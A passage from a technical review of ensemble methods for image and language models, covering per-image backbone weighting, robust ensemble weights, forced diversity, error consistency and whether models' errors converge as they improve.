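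Labelled images from the target dataset appear to be the main cause of the large gains. Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues also used the labels more simply, by fitting a linear classifier to each backbone's features. The table gives averages over the 21 datasets, calculated from their published accuracies.

| Method | Average accuracy | EuroSAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single backbone, zero-shot | 68.4% | 48.0% |
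| Nine zero-shot backbones, weights adjusted for each image | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Best single backbone with a fitted classifier | 86.0% | 97.1% |

A single backbone with a fitted classifier beat the nine-backbone ensemble on 18 of the 21 datasets. The weighting network can itself learn about the classes. For instance, if one backbone is unusually good at recognising forests, the network can learn what forests look like and give that backbone more weight on them. This would also help explain why the gains were largest where the backbones' correct answers overlapped least, because zero-shot CLIP does poorly on several of those datasets, such as EuroSAT and the tissue slides, and training on labels can help more there.

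Combining the backbones helped much less once each had its own fitted classifier. Adjusting the weights for each image gained 1.6 points on average, and averaging the logits gained 1.3. Oracle accuracy was 9.1 points above the best fitted backbone, so per-image weighting recovered about 18% of the gap. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 84.0% to 84.7%, only 9% of the gap to the oracle's 91.8%. When all the members have already learned from the target labels, a gain of one or two points is more realistic than 39.

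### Direct measurements on shifted ImageNet sets

The 21 datasets mostly have their own classes and labels. To test a finished ImageNet ensemble, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues trained the weighting network on ImageNet and applied it unchanged to four shifted datasets. The table compares their results with those of Wortsman and colleagues, who averaged zero-shot CLIP with two EfficientNets. Each figure is the ensemble's accuracy minus that of its best member, in percentage points.

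| Test set | Nine CLIP backbones | CLIP and EfficientNet-B6 | CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +2.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | +2.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| ObjectNet | Not tested | +0.8 | +3.3 |
| ImageNet-A | −2.0 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Direct evidence is scarce. Neither group reports oracle accuracies for the shifted sets, so the share of the gap recovered there is unknown. If the nine backbones had the same 12.4-point gap on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, their ensemble would have recovered about 17% of it. On ImageNet-A, the ensemble did worse than its best member, so it recovered none of the gap.

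The pairs with EfficientNets, which are the better test of different training, gained up to 3.3 points under shift even though they lost a little on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of the difference between their members can therefore be used on unfamiliar images without labels from those images. But two pairs that share the same CLIP model are a narrow basis for a general estimate.

Combining the nine CLIP backbones raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by about as much as the ensemble's higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. The best backbone scored 70.3%, which is 5.5 points above what the formula fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts, and the ensemble scored 72.4%, which is 5.1 points above. The pairs with EfficientNets also had less effective robustness than CLIP alone, as calculated earlier.

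Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues suggest that a more complex decision boundary caused the loss on ImageNet-A. The ensemble weights, learned on ordinary photographs, may also have given too much influence to smaller backbones that fail on these harder images. Five of the nine backbones are ResNets. They were trained with CLIP, unlike the ResNet-50 whose errors were used to select ImageNet-A's images, but they may share some of its weaknesses.

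### Choosing weights for an unknown shift

One way to avoid this problem is to choose weights that do not depend too heavily on the reference data. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, do this for members that have already finished training. Their ensemble averages the members' probabilities with one fixed weight per member. Instead of minimising the average loss on reference data, they set an acceptable loss τ and look for weights with the lowest fragility. Fragility is the smallest number κ for which

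loss under a new mix of classes ≤ τ + κ × distance of that mix from the reference mix

holds for every possible mix. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and τ is 0.5. One set of weights gives losses of 0.2 and 0.6 on the two classes, averaging 0.40. Another gives 0.44 and 0.48, averaging 0.46. Ordinary fitting selects the first set, but that set's average loss exceeds 0.5 once the second class makes up more than three quarters of the data. The second set's average loss stays below 0.5 for any mix of the two classes, so its fragility is zero.

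The algorithm alternates between finding the mix of classes on which the current weights perform worst and improving the weights for that mix. Because Cetinkaya and colleagues use the Brier score, the loss on each class is a quadratic function of the weights, so the algorithm can summarise the labelled data once and work from the summary.

The method was tested on text, with an ensemble of eight language models. In the most severe test, every example belonged to the class the models found hardest.

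| Weights | Film reviews (SST-5) | Question types (TREC) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.3% | 60.8% |
| Equal | 25.1% | 61.7% |
| Fitted to the reference data | 28.3% | 67.1% |
| Chosen for the worst case within a set of groups | 32.5% | 69.9% |
| Lowest fragility | 36.3% | 72.0% |

This test favours weights that protect difficult classes. With only one class left, always predicting it would score 100%. The gains over the best single model were smaller and covered a wider range of conditions. Averaged over all degrees of shift, they were 0.4 points on the film reviews and 2.8 on the question types. They were 0.6 points on news headlines from later years and 0.5 on online comments about different groups of people.

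On the film reviews, raising τ improved accuracy on the hardest class until τ reached about 0.9, but it reduced accuracy when there was no shift.

It is unclear how well the method would work for photographs. The theory covers changes in how common each class is, assuming that examples within a class stay the same. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R mainly change what each class looks like. The later headlines are a closer parallel because writing styles and topics change over time, and the method's advantage on them was small.

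Keeping the members well calibrated would help any rule that uses their confidence. In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) look for a way to do this with little computation in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and test it on photographs of cauliflower and sweet pepper crops. All members share one frozen pretrained network, and each adds its own small set of trained weights, saved at a different point in a single training run.

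Farag and colleagues report that these ensembles are competitive with ensembles that store every weight of each member, in both segmentation quality and calibration under shift, and need much less storage. Because the members share a pretrained network and a training run, the experiment does not test whether different architectures or pretraining would improve calibration further.

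## Whether errors become more alike as models improve

An ensemble gains only from mistakes that its members do not share, and better models make fewer mistakes. If the remaining mistakes also become more alike, combining models will help less as the models improve. Someone building an ensemble could respond by training the members to disagree or by choosing members that already do. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham (2023) tested both approaches.

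### Training members to disagree

They trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The members of each ensemble shared an architecture and learned together, with an extra term in the training loss:

training loss = average member loss + γ × predictive diversity

When γ is zero, this is the ordinary training of a homogeneous ensemble. A negative γ rewards disagreement and a positive γ penalises it. Since predictive diversity is the average member loss minus the ensemble's loss, setting γ to −0.9 is the same as minimising 0.1 × average member loss + 0.9 × ensemble loss, which puts little weight on how well each member does individually. Three other versions used different measures of disagreement, such as the variance of the probabilities for the true class.

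The effect depended on network size. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11 and WideResNet-28-10. In the table, an ensemble counts as better or worse only if its accuracy differed from that of an ordinary ensemble by more than two standard errors.

| | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rewarded, small networks | 73% | 13% | 14% |
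| Disagreement rewarded, large networks | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Disagreement penalised, small networks | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Disagreement penalised, large networks | 24% | 50% | 26% |

The first row adds up the published results for each measure of disagreement, covering 86 ensembles. (A summary table in the paper gives 78% of 85.) Rewarding variance helped all 20 small-network ensembles that used it, while one of the other measures helped 10 of 23 and hurt 11. With large networks, every measure hurt at least half of the ensembles. The exact percentages depend on which values of γ the researchers tried, but the contrast between small and large networks is too big for that choice to explain.

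Ensembles of three ResNet-18s reached 71.49% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training. Accuracy was 71.10% when training encouraged disagreement with γ at −0.5, and 70.16% with γ at −0.9. A slight penalty on disagreement gave 71.37%. Repeated runs on ImageNet were not feasible, so the smaller differences may be noise. The CIFAR-10 ensembles followed the same pattern on the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1, so forced disagreement did not help under that shift either.

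### Why forced disagreement damages good predictions

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, two members that are already almost certain of the right answer can disagree only if one becomes less certain. The next table shows this with invented probabilities for the true class and the corresponding log loss.

| | Members' probabilities | Average member loss | Predictive diversity | Ensemble loss |
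|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy image, members agree | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Easy image, members disagree | 0.99, 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Hard image, members agree | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Hard image, members disagree | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

On the hard image, one member can move towards the right answer while the other moves away, and the ensemble improves even though its average member gets worse. On the easy image, neither member can get much closer to the right answer. The ensemble's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.23, and its diversity barely increases.

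Rewarding disagreement would be harmless if it affected only images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but that would require identifying those images in advance. Abe and colleagues measured how much the members disagreed on each test image and checked whether an ordinary ensemble classified that image correctly. As the reward grew stronger, more of the images with the most disagreement were ones that an ordinary ensemble got right.

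Small networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, showed the same effect. But they make fewer confident, correct predictions, so they have fewer to lose. An ensemble of ResNet-50s is more than 90% confident on about 55% of ImageNet's validation images, and it classifies about 95% of those correctly.

To test whether the ceiling on probabilities is the problem, the researchers trained large networks with squared error, as in regression, where outputs have no upper limit and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Rewarding disagreement then improved 12 of 16 ensembles. Softening the training labels, which makes networks less confident, reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

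Penalising disagreement is usually harmless in large networks. This may be because it reduces variance in much the same way as making an overparameterised network larger, but that explanation is only a hypothesis.

All these ensembles were homogeneous, so their members disagreed little until the training loss made them differ. A ResNet-50 and a CLIP model disagree because they have learned different things, and neither had to become worse to do so. The same paper's survey of earlier methods is consistent with this distinction, since methods that encourage diversity had brought significant gains only with small networks or additional data.

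### The opportunity cost of diverse members

The second experiment used independently trained networks, so no network was made worse to increase diversity. The pool covered 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. The researchers grouped the networks by performance and formed each heterogeneous ensemble by drawing four at random from one group. They compared 1,050 of these ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet with 22 and 3 homogeneous ones, respectively.

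Heterogeneous ensembles generally had a lower loss than homogeneous ones whose average member was equally good. But the best ensembles had the strongest members, which disagreed very little with each other. The same was true on CINIC-10, ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2.

Abe and colleagues describe this as an opportunity cost, because choosing members for their diversity means giving up the better ensemble that stronger members would have formed. Suppose four weaker networks have an average loss of 1.00 and a predictive diversity of 0.20, and four stronger ones have an average loss of 0.70 and a diversity of 0.08. The ensembles' losses are 0.80 and 0.62. Averaging reduces the weaker group's loss by more than twice as much, but its ensemble's loss is still 0.18 higher. If two sets of networks are equally strong, the more diverse set is the better choice.

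Older kinds of ensemble behave differently. Among random forests, the most diverse was also the best. As the researchers made ResNets wider, the ensembles kept improving, but their diversity first rose and then fell.

Part of that fall in diversity is arithmetic. An ensemble's log loss cannot be negative, so its predictive diversity cannot exceed the average loss of its members. If that average is 0.3, diversity cannot reach 0.5, however different the members' mistakes are. Low diversity among strong networks therefore does not prove that their remaining mistakes are more alike.

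The pool, though large, was also narrow. The paper does not list the ImageNet models individually, but they came from the group's 2022 study and from the collection of Taori and colleagues, which is older than CLIP. The pool apparently had no image-text models, whose errors differ most from those of ordinary ImageNet networks. The tests also left out ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, where image-text models have their largest advantages. The evidence for the opportunity cost is strong for networks trained on the same labelled images, but the cost may be smaller for a pool with more varied training data.

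### Fewer errors or more similar errors

To find out whether errors become more alike, one has to correct for accuracy. Error consistency (κ), which Geirhos and colleagues used to compare networks, does this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on an image here if both are right or both are wrong. If both have accuracy a, independent errors would make them agree on a share a² + (1 − a)² of the images. It follows that

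error inconsistency = 2a(1 − a)(1 − κ)

An ensemble can gain less as its members become more accurate, even if their errors are no more alike. If two models have a κ of 0.6, exactly one of them is right on 14.6% of the images when both are 76% accurate, and on 7.2% when both are 90% accurate. If the ensemble is right on 65% of those images (the conversion rate), its gain over its average member falls from 2.2 percentage points to 1.1. Smaller gains from newer models on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence that their errors are converging.

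A rough check is possible using the figures that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues published for seven models stronger than ResNet-50. The independence ratios with ResNet-50 calculated from these figures lie between 23% and 36%, where 100% means independent errors. The ratios do not fall steadily as accuracy rises, since EfficientNet-B3, the least accurate of the seven, and MPL, the most accurate, both have a ratio of about 23%. But each model is compared only with one old network, so the strong models' errors could still have become more like one another's.

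### Shared errors in language models

Researchers have measured the trend more directly in language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency to multiple-choice questions. The original measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their version, called CAPA, has three steps:

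1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Calculate the same quantity for two independent models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real models and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. This is the chance agreement.
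3. Subtract the chance agreement from the observed agreement, and divide by 1 minus the chance agreement.

Suppose every question has four options, and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.8. Chance agreement, the rate their accuracy alone would produce, is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.28. For two better models with an average of 0.9, chance agreement is 0.813, so an observed agreement of 0.85 gives a CAPA of 0.20. The better models agree more often, but their agreement exceeds chance by less.

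Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

CAPA also rises with models' confidence, which could exaggerate the trend. Suppose two identical models always split their probability evenly between the right answer and one of three wrong ones. Their CAPA is only 0.25, because answers drawn at random from their probabilities would agree only half the time. If better models are also more confident, their CAPA will rise even if their errors overlap no more than before. This does not seem to explain the whole trend, since Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other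 measures of similarity.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at the models' final answers and counted how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

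Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more wrong answers, but even after allowing for this, more accurate models shared more of them. According to the regression for the first leaderboard, two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer in 52% of the cases where both were wrong if each was one standard deviation less accurate than average, and in 74% if each was one standard deviation more accurate.

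These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often both fail. They matter to an ensemble because voting cannot correct a wrong answer that most members share, but if the wrong answers are scattered, the right one may still get the most votes. Some of the overlap may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both choose the correct option and be counted as making the same error.

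The two studies are only suggestive for image classifiers. Language models probably learn from much of the same web text, and exam questions often include a wrong option meant to be tempting. An ImageNet classifier, by contrast, chooses among 1,000 classes and may have been trained with ImageNet's labels, captions from the web or no labels at all.

### Similar representations in vision models

Most of the evidence for convergence in vision concerns representations, the numbers that networks compute internally, rather than errors. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, whatever their architecture or training data, and even if some work with images and others with text.

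*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measure similarity. Global measures, which compare how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs, give scores above zero even for unrelated networks. These scores rise with the networks' width, roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of inputs. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives two 12-layer networks 144 chances of a high score and two 48-layer networks 2,304.

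Local measures ask instead whether the two networks place the same inputs closest to each other. For unrelated networks, the expected overlap is

number of neighbours / (number of inputs − 1)

which is 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, however wide the networks are.

To correct all the measures in the same way, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs for one network so that they no longer matched the other's. They repeated the full comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. A real score counted as similarity only if it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. Networks still placed the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the global and local measures differ in what they compare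 as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

Networks that place the same images near each other do not necessarily make the same errors. Two networks may both place a photograph of a husky near photographs of wolves but draw the boundary between the classes on different sides of it, so that only one mistakes it for a wolf. Similar features did not imply shared errors either in the comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues.

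There is also evidence that vision models still differ according to how they were trained. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. It measured how similar each pair of models was on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The training objective strongly affected how consistent these similarities were across datasets, while architecture and model size did not appear to be major factors. The similarities were most consistent for self-supervised models. Models tended to group by objective, and image-text models were the most similar to one another.

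This is evidence against complete convergence, but the link to errors is again indirect. Ciernik and colleagues found that similar representations went with similar accuracy mainly on datasets from a single domain, such as one kind of object. On broader collections of photographs, the relationship varied widely. They also cite Baek and colleagues, who showed that when pairs of ImageNet classifiers are ranked by how often they agree, the ranking stays roughly the same on shifted images. If so, the pairs that disagree most on ordinary photographs should also be among those that disagree most on shifted ones.

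*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues against convergence between vision and language models. The two vision models it compared differed from text models about three times as much as from each other. But both were versions of DINOv3 in different sizes, so the result has little bearing on vision models with different training.

### Ensembles of recent vision-language models

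Newer ensemble experiments mostly use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, built one ensemble from four different families and another from four sizes of a single family, Qwen2.5-VL. They asked each model every question 16 times, then combined the answers either by majority vote or by following the model whose 16 answers varied least. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

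| | Four families, 7 to 12 billion parameters | One family, 3 to 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest member | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| Best member | 61.3% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 63.8% | 68.8% |
| Most consistent model | 66.6% | 71.7% |
| Gain of the last rule over the best member | 5.3 points | 1.8 points |

The mixed ensemble gained more, which fits the idea that different training still produces usefully different errors. But its members were also much closer in accuracy, which alone makes a gain easier to achieve. Repeated answers also contribute to the gain. Voting over 16 answers from a single model raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on average, and the individual members' accuracies appear to be based on single answers, without voting.

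Here too, a single larger model did as well as an ensemble of smaller ones, or better. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 66.7% by itself, about the same as the four mid-sized models together, which have 42 billion parameters in total. The 72-billion-parameter model beat the ensemble by more than three points.

In *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Tekin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors were strongly correlated between models with the same architecture and only weakly correlated between others. They used this to select ensemble members from a pool of six models. For MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, their method combined Qwen2.5-VL-7B (51.6%) with two much weaker models (35.9% and 39.0%) and left out InternVL2-8B (51.3%). The ensemble scored 56.1%, 4.5 points above its best member. On two other benchmarks,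 the gains were 2.3 and 1.9 points.

Selecting for diversity was not enough to produce these gains. When the selected models simply voted, they scored between 1.8 points below and 1.4 points above the best single model. The rest of the gains came from a small network trained on labelled questions to combine the models' probabilities, and from a separate rule for uncertain cases. The successful pairing with weak models is therefore an exception to the advice to use the strongest members, but it requires labelled data.

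Different families still share many weaknesses, as Bugaud's error correlations showed. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how much six models' answers depended on parts of an image by blurring those parts. Models from the same family were more alike in which images they failed to use, with an average correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.37 across families, but on one of the three benchmarks the difference was only 0.05. In the three pairs of models examined in detail, joint errors were most common when neither model was using the image.

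Asking one strong model again is a poor substitute for asking a second model. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, three attempts at following coloured paths through an image. The error consistency between attempts by the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two of a model's attempts both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42% to 74% of the time. Tong and colleagues also found that larger models tended to repeat their answers more and gained less from voting over them.

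None of these vision studies tracks error overlap, corrected for chance, from weaker to stronger models. They show that model families still differ and that even different families often fail on the same images, but both findings could hold whether overlap is rising, falling or stable. The trend in language models makes a rise plausible for multimodal models, which are built partly from language models. The case is weaker for image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv3, because the evidence mainly concerns their representations rather than their errors, and their training objectives still differ. A direct test would apply the method of Goel and colleagues to image classifiers, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers on ordinary and shifted photographs.
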